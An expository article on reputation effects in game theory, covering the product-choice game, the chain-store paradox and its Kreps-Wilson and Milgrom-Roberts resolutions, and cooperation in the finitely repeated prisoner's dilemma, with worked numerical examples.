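# Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Uncertainty about Player Types

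## Types, beliefs and what economists mean by a reputation

Reputation effects are a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. They arise in a long series of dealings when the others cannot observe one participant's character directly and so judge it by past conduct. If customers think a firm might be scrupulous by nature, even an unscrupulous firm has a reason to behave well, because its conduct affects what customers expect from it in the future.

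The formal theory dates from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), which showed that even a slight chance that a chain store enjoys price wars can keep most competitors out of its markets. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) later found a minimum payoff for a patient player when others have this kind of doubt about it. A single example can introduce most of the concepts behind these results.

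### The product-choice game

A game consists of players, the actions available to each of them, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome. *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson's (2013) survey chapter for the *Handbook of Game Theory*, uses an example called the product-choice game. A firm chooses between high and low effort, and at the same time a customer chooses between a customised product and a standard one. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

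| | Customer buys customised | Customer buys standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes high effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm makes low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

For example, a customer is better off with a made-to-measure suit if the tailor is careful, but would rather buy one off the peg if the tailor is careless.

High effort costs the firm one unit whatever the customer does. If she buys the customised product, the firm earns 3 from low effort and 2 from high effort. If she buys the standard product, it earns 1 from low effort and 0 from high effort. Low effort is therefore a dominant action, meaning it is the firm's better choice whichever product she buys.

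The customer's choice depends on the probability p that she attaches to high effort. The customised product gives her 3p on average, and the standard product gives her 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. The customised product is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, that is, when p is at least 1/2.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The product-choice game has only one, in which the firm chooses low effort, the customer buys the standard product, and each earns 1. Both would prefer high effort and a customised product, which would give the firm 2 and the customer 3, but the customer knows that the firm would choose low effort anyway.

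The difficulty would disappear if the firm could publicly commit to an effort level before the customer chose. It would sell the customised product and earn 2 if it committed to high effort, and sell the standard product and earn 1 if it committed to low effort. High effort is therefore the firm's Stackelberg action, the one it would most like to commit to publicly, and 2 is its Stackelberg payoff. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied leaders and followers in markets in 1934.

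The figure of 2 applies to a pure action, one the firm takes with certainty. Mailath (2007) points out in *Reputation Effects* that the firm would do better still by committing to a lottery that puts slightly more than half the probability on high effort. The customer would still buy the customised product, and the firm's average payoff would approach 5/2.

### Repeating the game

In a repeated game, the players play the same game, called the stage game, in every period. In the repeated product-choice game, the firm is a long-run player, which means it takes part in every period and cares about its future payoffs. The customers are short-run players, each of whom buys once and cares only about her own purchase. Before buying, each customer sees some record of what the firm did in the past. In the simplest version, this record shows the firm's actual effort, a condition economists call perfect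 monitoring.

A long-run player has to compare payoffs that arrive at different times. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one period from now and about 0.35 if it arrives ten periods from now. A patient player has a δ near 1. If the firm earns u₀ in the opening period, u₁ in the next and so on, its payoff in the repeated game is

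(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The factor 1 − δ keeps the total on the same scale as the table, so a firm earning 2 in every period has a payoff of 2.

Repetition does not help the firm if everybody knows when it will end. In the last of ten periods, the firm has no future to protect, so it chooses low effort, and the customer, expecting this, buys the standard product. Nothing the firm does in the ninth period can change the tenth, so it chooses low effort then too. The same argument applies to the eighth period and so on back to the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, implies that the one-period outcome occurs in every period, whether there are ten periods or a thousand.

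The argument requires a known last period. Suppose instead that the game goes on for ever and that customers buy the customised product as long as the firm has always made high effort. After a single lapse, all later customers buy the standard product and the firm never makes high effort again. A firm that always makes high effort earns 2 in every period. A firm that lapses earns 3 once and 1 in every later period, a discounted average of 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ. Lapsing is no more profitable than high effort if δ is at least 1/2, so high effort in every period is then an equilibrium.

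Low effort in every period is also an equilibrium, and Mailath notes that when δ is at least 1/2, the firm's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 1 to 2. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. In the version proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986), players can sustain any feasible payoffs in some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided they are patient enough and each gets more than the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it.

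Short-run players narrow the range of possible average payoffs. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, showed that such players must always make their best choice for the current period, since later rewards and punishments do not affect them. The firm cannot average 3 by selling shoddy customised goods forever, because no customer would buy one if she expected low effort.

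The firm also cannot reach 5/2 by mixing high and low effort if customers see only the effort it chose and not the probabilities it used. A firm will mix only if both actions are equally good for it, so lower profit later must offset the extra profit from low effort. This limits its best equilibrium payoff to 2. The range of possible payoffs is still wide, and the theory so far offers no reason to expect one near 2 rather than one near 1.

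### Two meanings of "reputation"

Many economists would say that the firm in the high-effort equilibrium has a reputation for good work, which it would lose at the first lapse. Mailath and Samuelson call this the interpretive approach. The analyst picks an equilibrium in which the threat of punishment sustains good conduct, then applies the word "reputation" to it. The label may be apt, but it adds nothing to the formal analysis. The link between past and future conduct holds in the equilibrium the analyst chose but fails in others. In the low-effort equilibrium, a customer who somehow saw fifty periods of high effort would still buy the standard product, and she would be right to do so.

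In a repeated game, the game that remains after any history is identical to the game at the start. The firm has the same actions and payoffs, infinitely many periods remain, and customers have nothing left to learn about the firm. A hundred periods of high effort therefore give a new customer no reason to expect high effort to continue, unless she is in an equilibrium where everyone treats past effort as a reason.

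In the plain repeated game, a firm cannot win customers over by working hard for a while at a loss, because they have no doubt about its type for it to remove. This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary idea of reputation, which suggests that such effort could persuade doubtful customers.

Mailath and Samuelson's alternative is the adverse selection approach, named for situations in which one side of a transaction knows something relevant about itself that the other side does not. Here customers are unsure what type of firm they face. A player's reputation is the probability that others currently assign to its being a particular type, and its past conduct is evidence about its type. The game no longer starts afresh each period, because a customer who has seen a hundred periods of high effort may know something that the first customer did not. Mailath and Samuelson speak of "reputation effects"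 only where this uncertainty restricts equilibrium behaviour or payoffs in ways that do not occur without it.

This approach requires the analyst to specify which kinds of firm customers consider possible, and the results can depend a good deal on that choice. The interpretive approach needs no such assumption, which is partly why it remains common in applied work. But it cannot explain why a good record should persuade anyone, which is most of what people want from a theory of reputation.

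### Types and Bayes' rule

A player's type is the kind of player it is, which only that player knows. A payoff type pursues some set of payoffs, which may differ from those in the table. The normal type of firm is a payoff type that maximises the payoffs in the table. A commitment type, which some economists call a behavioural type, follows a fixed strategy whatever its payoffs. Mailath's example is a firm whose technology, or some other characteristic, ensures high effort in every period.

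The chain store that Kreps and Wilson call "strong" is a payoff type, since it does better in the short run by fighting a competitor than by giving way. The distinction is not sharp. Mailath and Samuelson observe that one can rewrite the firm that always chooses high effort as a payoff type that earns 1 whenever it chooses high effort and 0 otherwise. It would not be enough for high effort to be the firm's best action within a single period, because it might still do something else for the sake of later rewards. The normal firm does this when it chooses high effort for fear of losing future customers, even though its best action within a single period is low effort.

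The prior μ is the probability that customers assign to the commitment type before the game begins, and μ_t is the probability they assign to it after t periods. Economists usually take μ to be small, so that the game with uncertainty stays close to the game without it. Customers update by Bayes' rule, multiplying μ by the probability that the commitment type would have acted as the firm did and dividing by the overall probability of that action across all types.

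Suppose that μ is 0.1, that the commitment type always makes high effort, and that customers expect the normal type to make high effort with probability 0.4 in each of the first two periods. (The 0.4 is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, and the example is not an equilibrium.) For the first customer the probability of high effort is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. This is below one half, so she buys the standard product. The firm then makes high effort. By Bayes' rule

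μ₁ = 0.1 / 0.46 ≈ 0.22.

The second customer puts the probability of high effort at about 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.4, or 0.53, so she buys the customised product. She still thinks the firm is normal with a probability of about 0.78. A modest reputation is enough to change her choice because a normal firm might also make the effort.

How much customers learn from high effort depends on what they expected of the normal type. If they had been certain that a normal firm would make high effort, seeing it would have left μ at 0.1, but if they had been certain that it would not, one period of high effort would have raised μ to 1. A single period of low effort reduces the firm's reputation to zero, because the commitment type never makes low effort.

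### Equilibrium when beliefs matter

Nash equilibrium is too weak a standard for these games because it allows threats that nobody would carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that the simplest proof of the folk theorem has this defect. In that proof, the other players punish anyone who departs from the agreed conduct by holding down that player's payoff forever, even though doing so may hurt the punishers too. In games without hidden types, subgame perfect equilibrium removes the problem by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those the players do not expect.

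When types are hidden, a customer's best choice also depends on what she believes about the firm. In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) therefore made beliefs part of the definition of equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, every player who has to act holds a belief about what has happened so far, including the other players' types. These beliefs must be consistent with the equilibrium strategies and follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Each player's strategy must also be optimal for the rest of the game given those beliefs, even at points that the equilibrium strategies never reach.

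An example of Mailath's shows why the words "wherever it applies" matter. Suppose customers assign probability 0.1 to a firm that always makes high effort, 0.1 to a firm that always makes low effort, and 0.8 to the normal type. The normal firm and the customers follow the strategies described earlier, with high effort and customised products until the first lapse. High effort in the opening period rules out the low-effort type and raises the probability of the high-effort type from 0.10 to 0.1/0.9, about 0.11. The probability then stays there for ever, because the two remaining types behave identically.

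Suppose the firm now exerts low effort in the fifth period. Neither remaining type was going to do that, so the event had probability zero, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The analyst therefore has to specify what customers believe. The natural choice is that they believe the firm is normal. They then expect low effort from then on and buy the standard product, which punishes the firm even though each customer is only buying what they prefer.

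Kreps and Wilson had to make the same kind of choice for a chain store that gives way to a competitor when everyone expects it to fight. They assumed that all later competitors would take the store to be weak and never reconsider. They conceded that this was "somewhat arbitrary", since some other beliefs would also have supported an equilibrium, though not all would have.

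## The chain store that fights entrants to look tough

Selten (1978) described the chain-store game, which Kreps and Wilson later solved, in *The chain store paradox*. A chain has branches in twenty towns, and in each town one local competitor is thinking of opening a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another, and each knows everything that has happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor opens a shop, the chain can either start a price war, which hurts both of them, or share the market.

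Kreps and Wilson gave the game the following payoffs in each market.

| | Entrant's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0 | a |
| **Entrant enters, store gives way** | b | 0 |
| **Entrant enters, store fights** | b − 1 | −1 |

Here a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1. The store loses 1 if it fights an entrant and gains a if it has a market to itself. An entrant gains b if the store gives way and loses 1 − b if the store fights.

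With only one market, the entrant enters and the store gives way. The store would like to threaten a price war, but once the entrant has opened, fighting earns the store −1 and giving way earns it 0, so the entrant has no reason to believe the threat.

Backward induction rules out fighting the first few of twenty entrants to deter the rest, though this seems the obvious strategy. In the last town the store has no later entrants to deter, so it gives way whatever happened before, and the entrant there should expect this even after watching nineteen price wars. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the last entrant, and the same reasoning extends back to the first town, as it did for the firm in the product-choice game.

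Selten thought that real people would not play like this, and he called the conflict between the logic and the likely behaviour a paradox. In an earlier version, *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), he suggested that explaining their behaviour seemed to require a theory of limited rationality.

### Adding a small doubt

Kreps and Wilson kept the players fully rational and changed what the entrants know. With probability μ the store is strong, which means that it earns 0 from fighting an entrant and −1 from giving way. Otherwise it is weak and has the payoffs in the table. Only the store knows which it is. (Kreps and Wilson write δ for this probability, but δ remains the discount factor here.)

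The markets are numbered backwards, so entrant N moves first and entrant 1 moves last. Let r_n be the store's reputation for being strong when entrant n decides. The first entrant knows only the prior, so r_N = μ.

If an entrant expects a fight with probability f, its average payoff from entering is (1 − f)b + f(b − 1) = b − f. It enters if f is below b and stays out if f is above b.

In the last market, a strong store fights and a weak one gives way, so the probability of a fight, f, equals the store's reputation, r₁. Entrant 1 stays out if r₁ is above b.

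Suppose entrant 2 has entered and the store is weak. If the store gives way, it reveals its weakness and earns nothing in either market. If it fights, it loses 1 now but may keep entrant 1 out, which is worth a. When r₂ is above b, the weak store fights for certain. Entrant 1 therefore learns nothing from the fight, so it still believes the store is strong with probability above b and stays out.

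When r₂ is below b, the weak store must randomise in equilibrium. If it always fought, entrant 1 would learn nothing from a fight and would come in anyway. If it always gave way, a fight would prove that the store was strong and would keep entrant 1 out, so a weak store would do better to fight. The weak store therefore fights with the probability that makes a fight raise its reputation to exactly b, which leaves entrant 1 indifferent between entering and staying out. After a fight, entrant 1 stays out with probability 1/a, so the weak store's expected gain from fighting equals the 1 it loses in the fight.

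By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a fight is r₂/f. Setting this equal to b gives f = r₂/b. Entrant 2 stays out if f is above b, that is, if r₂ is above b². This threshold is lower than entrant 1's, and repeating the argument gives b³ for entrant 3 and bⁿ for entrant n.

The whole sequential equilibrium is as follows. Entrant n stays out if r_n is above bⁿ, enters if it is below, and stays out with probability 1/a if it is exactly bⁿ. A strong store always fights. A weak store gives way in the last market. In earlier markets it fights for certain if r_n is at least bⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise fights with probability

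(1 − bⁿ⁻¹)r_n / ((1 − r_n)bⁿ⁻¹).

If nobody enters, the store's reputation stays where it was. A fight raises it to bⁿ⁻¹ if it was lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Giving way reduces it to zero permanently.

### An example with one chance in ten

Kreps and Wilson trace the equilibrium for b = 1/2 and μ = 1/10. The table shows the case where the store fights every entry and entrants 3 and 2 both enter.

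| Entrant | Store's reputation | Threshold | Chance that a weak store fights | Overall chance of a fight | Entrant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and earlier | 1/10 | 1/32 or less | 1 | 1 | stays out |
| 4 | 1/10 | 1/16 | 7/9 | 0.8 | stays out |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0.4 | enters |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.5 | indifferent |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | indifferent |

A weak store would certainly fight entrant 5 or anyone earlier, so those entrants all stay out. It might give way to entrant 4, but the chance of a fight is still 0.8. Entry breaks even at one half, so entrant 4 stays out too.

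Entrant 3 expects a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, so it enters. If the store gives way, entrants 2 and 1 know that the store is weak, and both enter unopposed. If the store fights, its reputation rises to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4.

Entrant 2 is now indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out with probability 1/a. If it stays out, the store's reputation remains at 1/4, which is too low to deter entrant 1. If entrant 2 enters, a weak store again fights with probability 1/3, and a second fight raises its reputation to 1/2. Entrant 1 is then indifferent too, and a weak store will give way if entrant 1 enters.

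In a chain of twenty markets, the first seventeen entrants stay out without the store having to fight. A weak store earns 17a from those markets and nothing on average from the last three. If entrants were certain the store was weak, instead of thinking it had a one-in-ten chance of being tough, it would earn nothing.

### Why one chance in a thousand is enough

The thresholds shrink quickly as the number of remaining markets grows. With b = 1/2, the threshold for entrant 10 is 1/1,024, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is strong keeps that entrant out. At those odds, a weak store would be certain to fight an entrant with eleven or more markets left. If the chance were one in a million, it would be certain to fight with twenty-one or more left.

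An entrant comes in only if it thinks the probability of a fight is at most b. A strong store always fights, so by Bayes' rule a fight in that market must multiply the store's reputation by at least 1/b. With b = 1/2, each such fight at least doubles it. A reputation of one in a thousand can double only nine times without passing 1, so only a limited number of entrants will come in while the store keeps fighting. If the chain has more markets, more entrants stay out.

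The more attractive entry is, the more markets are exposed at the end. If b is 0.9, an entrant gains 0.9 when the chain accommodates it and loses only 0.1 when the chain fights, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is tough deters entry only while at least sixty-six markets remain. Reputation therefore protects a chain of twenty shops in very profitable towns less than the usual example suggests.

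The store also has to care enough about the future. Fighting lowers its payoff by 1 today and can raise it by at most a in each later period. If the game is long enough, those gains are worth up to δa/(1 − δ) today, which exceeds 1 only if δ is above 1/(a + 1). Kreps and Wilson find that below this level a weak store does not fight the first entrant. Above it, early entrants still stay out, although play near the end can become more complicated.

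The model gives the same result whether the store faces N entrants or one entrant with N opportunities to enter. The two cases differ when the store is also unsure about the entrant, because both sides may then keep up a costly price war to protect their reputations.

### Plausible beliefs

The folk theorem allows many equilibria in the repeated game, so it matters whether this equilibrium is the only one here. Kreps and Wilson found others that they considered unreasonable. In one example, there are two markets, b is 1/2, and the store is strong with probability 2/3. Entrant 2 enters, and the store yields whether it is strong or weak. Entrant 1 then stays out, but would have entered if the store had fought.

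This is a sequential equilibrium. Both types give way, so entrant 1 learns nothing from seeing the store do so and still assigns probability 2/3 to a strong store, which is enough to deter it. Neither type fights, so Bayes' rule does not determine what entrant 1 would believe after a fight, and in this equilibrium it would lower its estimate to 1/4. A strong store therefore prefers to give way, because it loses 1 today and earns *a* tomorrow, whereas fighting would earn it nothing in either market.

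The weakness of this equilibrium is that entrant 1 takes a fight as evidence that the store does not like fighting. Kreps and Wilson call beliefs plausible if replacing some cases of giving way with fights, while leaving the rest of the history unchanged, never lowers the store's reputation. Under this condition, every sequential equilibrium has the same play as the one described above, at least along the path that the players actually follow. (The exception is when μ happens to equal one of the thresholds exactly, since the entrant concerned can then randomise in any way.)

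Most people would accept this mild condition for a store that either likes or dislikes price wars. But it is an extra assumption about how people interpret unexpected events, and sequential equilibrium does not guarantee uniqueness without it.

### Milgrom and Roberts's version

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) presents a closely related model and appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*. In this model, the ordinary store always loses money in the short run by fighting. Entrants don't know how much, and they see a slight chance that the store follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone or, less importantly, of sharing every market. These rule-following stores are commitment types, unlike Kreps and Wilson's strong store. Entrants also differ in what else they could do with their money.

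In this version nobody needs to randomise. An ordinary store fights if its cost of fighting is low enough, and it will accept a higher cost when more markets remain. A store that has fought before has shown either that its cost of fighting is low or that it follows the fighting rule.

Price wars can break out early in this model, because an entrant with very poor alternatives may come in even when it is sure the store will fight. In the simpler model, the early entrants all stay out, so there are no fights until near the end. This model's equilibrium is unique without any condition on plausible beliefs. As long as the store has never given way, the rule-following store would also have fought whenever the store fights, so Bayes' rule applies.

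Milgrom and Roberts also worked out the maximum number of entrants that would challenge a store that always fights. If every entrant earns 0 when the store fights, 1 when it shares the market, and at least 0.75 elsewhere, an entrant will come in only if the chance of a fight is below one quarter. Each fight therefore at least quadruples the probability that the store follows the fighting rule. If that probability starts at about one in a thousand, at most four entrants will come in, however many markets there are. At one in a million the maximum is nine, and at one in a billion it is fourteen.

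The practical question behind the model was whether competition authorities should take predatory pricing seriously. Many economists argued that a firm would not rationally lose money to drive out a rival, since new rivals would appear as soon as it raised prices again. Milgrom and Roberts replied that the firm may be trying to deter rivals who have not yet entered. They mention shipping companies that sent out "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but admit that it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter later entrants. Such examples are consistent with the theory but are weak tests of it.

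The theory also needs a reason for the entrants' doubt, and Milgrom and Roberts suggest several. The price war might be part of a larger plan that entrants cannot see, or the store might have committed itself to fighting. Its decisions might result from bargaining among managers, with no single objective, or it might be wrong about how entrants will react.

### When everyone knows that the store is weak

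Milgrom and Roberts use a small example to show that deterrence can survive even if every entrant knows that the store is weak. Selten's argument requires the store's weakness to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

A store faces two entrants in turn, and there are three equally likely situations. In situation A, the store is a predator that always fights. In B and C, it is an ordinary store that loses 0.2 by fighting, earns 0 by sharing and earns 1 if the entrant stays out. An entrant earns 1 if the store shares, 0 if it fights the entrant and 0.8 by staying out. The first entrant always knows which situation holds. The second can recognise C but cannot tell A from B. The store knows whether it is a predator. An ordinary store cannot tell B from C, so it does not know whether the second entrant knows it is ordinary.

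Suppose the true situation is C, so all three firms know that the store is ordinary. But the store thinks there is an even chance that the situation is B, in which the second entrant is still unsure about it. Fighting the first entrant loses the store 0.2. In B, the second entrant would then think there is an even chance that the store is a predator, expect only 0.5 from entering, and stay out to earn 0.8. In C, it would enter regardless. Fighting is therefore worth −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 to the store on average, while sharing would reveal that it is ordinary in both situations and earn it 0. The store would fight, and the first entrant, who can work this out, stays out despite knowing that the store is not a predator.

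The reputation effect can arise even if no entrant doubts the store's type, as long as it is possible that someone else does. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with pointing out that this can also happen in their model, and they remark that common knowledge is a very strong assumption about real markets. This makes the reputation result easier to believe than the phrase "a store that enjoys price wars" might suggest.

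### Other ways out of the paradox

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, had already argued that the problem came from treating other players' choices as certain. He thought each player should estimate the probabilities of everyone's later moves and work backwards from those estimates.

Rosenthal's main illustration is a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Backward induction tells the first player to stop at once. Rosenthal supposes instead that people usually make the better choice but are less reliable when little is at stake. At the last move, the better choice is to stop, and the player does so with probability 0.9. This makes continuing slightly more attractive one move earlier, where the probability of stopping falls to 0.78. The effect accumulates as the calculation works backward, and the players are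 continuing for certain well before it reaches the opening move. Rosenthal argues that doubts about the chain store's last few decisions would accumulate in much the same way and keep most early entrants out.

Rosenthal's approach requires no hidden types and is probably closer to how a nervous shopkeeper would think. Its weakness is that the probabilities come from the analyst's judgement about how people err. Kreps and Wilson made this criticism but admitted that their own model has a similar problem, since its result depends on an assumption about what entrants are unsure of. However, entrants in their model correctly anticipate what each type of store will do, whereas Rosenthal's approach doesn't guarantee that anyone's estimates are right.

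Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, tried to restore deterrence without any doubt about the store's payoffs. He redrew the game in each market so that the store decides how it would respond before the entrant chooses, but the entrant does not see the decision. Trockel considers this equivalent to Selten's story, because the store's decision matters only if someone enters. In the redrawn game, however, "stay out" and "fight" form a sequential equilibrium. The entrant does best to stay out if the store plans to fight, and the store loses nothing by planning to fight an entrant that is sure to stay out.

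Over twenty markets, the store could build a record of fighting entrants. With Selten's original payoffs, the store earns 5 when an entrant stays out, 2 when the store shares the market and 0 when it fights. If it fights the first seven entrants and the next nine stay out, it has earned 45 with four markets left, compared with 40 from sharing all twenty.

If the entrant stays out, the store is indifferent between planning to fight and planning to share. But if there is any chance that the entrant will come in by mistake, planning to share is better. Trockel concedes that entry followed by sharing is therefore still the only perfect equilibrium under Selten's stricter concept, which allows for small mistakes. Peaceful entry also remains a sequential equilibrium in the redrawn game, and nothing in the model favours deterrence over it. This is reputation only in the interpretive sense. *Does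 Informational Equivalence Preserve Strategic Behavior?* (2020) tested Trockel's game experimentally and found some support for deterrence, but players more often chose the strategies predicted by a competing "equality" hypothesis.

Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, challenged the reputation models more directly by examining what makes a store tough. They took up Milgrom and Roberts's suggestion that the store may have bound itself to fight, perhaps by building extra capacity or signing contracts that reward its managers for price wars. In Adolph and Wolfstetter's model, a tough store has the same payoffs as a weak one but can commit at the start to a plan for every market. Entrants see this plan with a small chance of error. The prior probability that the store is tough is below b, which is too low to deter an entrant in a single market.

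The only possible outcome is that every entrant comes in and the store never fights. To see why, suppose first that entrants cannot see the plan and that the tough store's last planned fight is in market 5. Neither type fights in the four markets that follow, so everyone enters them. A weak store therefore gains nothing by fighting in market 5 and gives way there. In earlier markets it copies the tough store, so entrant 5 learns nothing from the store's record, still thinks the store is probably weak, and comes in. The fight then lowers the tough store's profit and deters nobody, so the store would have done better to leave it out of the plan. The same reasoning applies to whichever fight comes last, so the plan cannot contain any fights.

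Letting entrants see the plan with a small error does not help. In equilibrium they know which plan a tough store would choose, so they attribute any different plan they observe to error, and the store cannot change their expectations by changing its plan. They also cannot use the signal to identify a tough store, because a weak one can announce the same plan without lowering its payoff.

The argument weakens the case for attributing toughness to a deliberate commitment that outsiders can see only imperfectly. It does not apply to a store that fights because its managers like price wars or because it follows a rule unthinkingly, since such a store does not choose its plan. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude commitments to choose among plans at random, and acknowledge that allowing them might produce other equilibria in which commitment keeps its value.

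## Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, and the choice of commitment type

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about one player's type can sustain cooperation through most of a long game, even if both players know exactly when it will end. The same four people had produced the two chain-store models.

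Their game has the following payoffs in each round, with Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | b, a |
| **Row defects** | a, b | 0, 0 |

Here a is greater than 1 and b is negative. Their sum is less than 2, so the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than they would by always cooperating. They play N rounds, see all past actions and add up their payoffs without discounting.

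If both players are known to be normal, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. Kreps and colleagues found this disturbing because people in experiments commonly cooperate for at least part of the game and earn more than the theory predicts.

The chain store's strong type fights in every market, but a type that always takes the same action would not induce cooperation here. If Column thought that Row might be bound to cooperate in every round, she would still defect, since that would raise her payoff now without lowering it later. To cooperate, she needs to think that Row might reward cooperation and punish defection. Kreps and colleagues therefore suppose that, with probability μ, Row can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever Column did in the round before. Otherwise he is normal. Column is certainly normal.

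### Why a normal player imitates tit-for-tat

If Row does something a tit-for-tat player would never do, it becomes common knowledge that he is normal. Backward induction then applies to the remaining rounds, so both players defect until the end and earn nothing more.

Row therefore always defects after Column has defected. A tit-for-tat Row is committed to doing so. A normal Row who cooperated at that point would reveal that he is normal and earn nothing afterwards, so he does better to defect and gain in the current round.

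Column can secure a share of the gains from cooperation. Suppose that n rounds remain, that she now assigns probability q to Row being a tit-for-tat player, and that she cooperated in the last round. She could cooperate until Row first defects and then defect in every remaining round. Against a tit-for-tat Row, she earns 1 per round, or n in total. Against a normal Row, her worst outcome is a single payoff of b. Her expected total payoff is therefore at least qn + b. If she defected in the last round, she must first cooperate through one round of retaliation, which lowers this bound to q(n − 1) + 2b.

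A normal Row can use this to guarantee himself a payoff by playing tit-for-tat. Column does at least as well against tit-for-tat as against his equilibrium strategy, so her guarantee still holds. Row's total never falls more than a − b below hers, because she can exploit him only once before he retaliates, and he recovers the difference when she returns to cooperation. He is therefore guaranteed at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.

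Now suppose Column has just cooperated. If a normal Row defects, he earns at most a in this round and nothing after it. If he cooperates, he earns at least b in this round and q(n − 2) + 3b − a in the rest. Cooperation is better if

q(n − 2) + 4b − a > a, or n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

As long as this holds, both types of Row behave identically, so Column learns nothing about Row's type and q stays at μ. A normal Row therefore plays tit-for-tat while more than (2a − 4b + 2μ)/μ rounds remain.

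With a = 1.5, b = −1 and μ = 0.1, the formula gives 7.2/0.1 = 72 rounds, whatever the length of the game. Row is therefore sure to play tit-for-tat for the first 28 rounds of a 100-round game and the first 928 rounds of a 1,000-round game.

Column might still defect occasionally during those rounds, but a single defection reduces her payoff over two rounds from 2 to 0.5. She earns 1.5 by defecting, then loses 1 when she returns to cooperation while Row retaliates. Kreps and colleagues use this loss to show that, in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on N. They also show that players could improve on any equilibrium with early defections by omitting them. If players avoid such equilibria, nobody defects in the example while more than 73 rounds remain.

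Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose. With the same a and b but μ close to 1, their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although one would expect it only in the last round. The figure of 72 therefore limits how early cooperation can break down but does not predict when it will. They did not work out the full equilibrium because play near the end is complicated.

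The bound also grows quickly as the doubt shrinks. At one chance in a thousand, it is about 7,000 rounds, whereas in the chain-store example the same odds made a weak store certain to fight with only eleven markets left. Some of this difference may arise because the bound is loose.

As in Milgrom and Roberts's example with two entrants, the result can hold even if both players know that Row is normal. Suppose Column knows this, but Row thinks there is a slight chance that she is still unsure. He plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive her, and she goes along with it because she also benefits from cooperation. Kreps and colleagues extend the example to further layers of uncertainty, such as Column being unsure whether Row knows that she knows. Cooperation lasts until near the end as long as Row's normality is not common knowledge.

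### Players who enjoy cooperating

No single-round payoffs, added up over the game, would make a player follow tit-for-tat whatever he expected his opponent to do. Kreps and colleagues therefore tried a second model in which the uncertainty is only about single-round payoffs, as in Kreps and Wilson's chain store model. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. For a player who does, a is less than 1, so cooperating is the best reply to cooperation.

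In one sequential equilibrium of this model, both players cooperate until the last few rounds. If either defects early, the other concludes that the defector is an ordinary player with *a* above 1, and both defect from then on.

This requires doubt on both sides. If Column's a is certain to be above 1, she will defect in the last round. Row will defect as well, even if he enjoys mutual cooperation, because cooperating alone would earn him b. Backward induction then rules out cooperation in earlier rounds too.

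Even with doubt on both sides, cooperation is only one possible outcome. Two players who were certain that they both enjoyed mutual cooperation could still defect, because each prefers to defect if the other does. Defection throughout is therefore also an equilibrium, and requiring plausible beliefs, as Kreps and Wilson did for the chain store, does not rule it out. Cooperation depends on each player expecting the other to cooperate. The first model avoids this problem because a tit-for-tat player opens with cooperation whatever he expects.

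### Other types support other outcomes

Fudenberg and Maskin examined what happens if the small doubt concerns some other type. In their 1986 folk theorem article, they also proved a version of the theorem for long games with a known end. By varying the commitment type, they could support almost any payoffs that infinite repetition allows, however low they set that type's probability.

The simpler of their two constructions starts from a plan that gives each player a higher payoff than a one-round equilibrium would. With probability μ, each player is a commitment type, who follows the plan until someone departs from it and plays the one-round equilibrium from then on. After a departure, the other players conclude that whoever departed is normal, and normal players switch to the one-round equilibrium too.

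Suppose the plan is to cooperate in every round of the earlier example, and n rounds remain. A player who defects earns 1.5 now and nothing later. A player who keeps to the plan earns n if the other player is the commitment type, and at worst −1 if the other player is normal, for an average of at least 0.1n − 0.9. Keeping to the plan is better when n is above 24, so two normal players can cooperate until 24 rounds remain.

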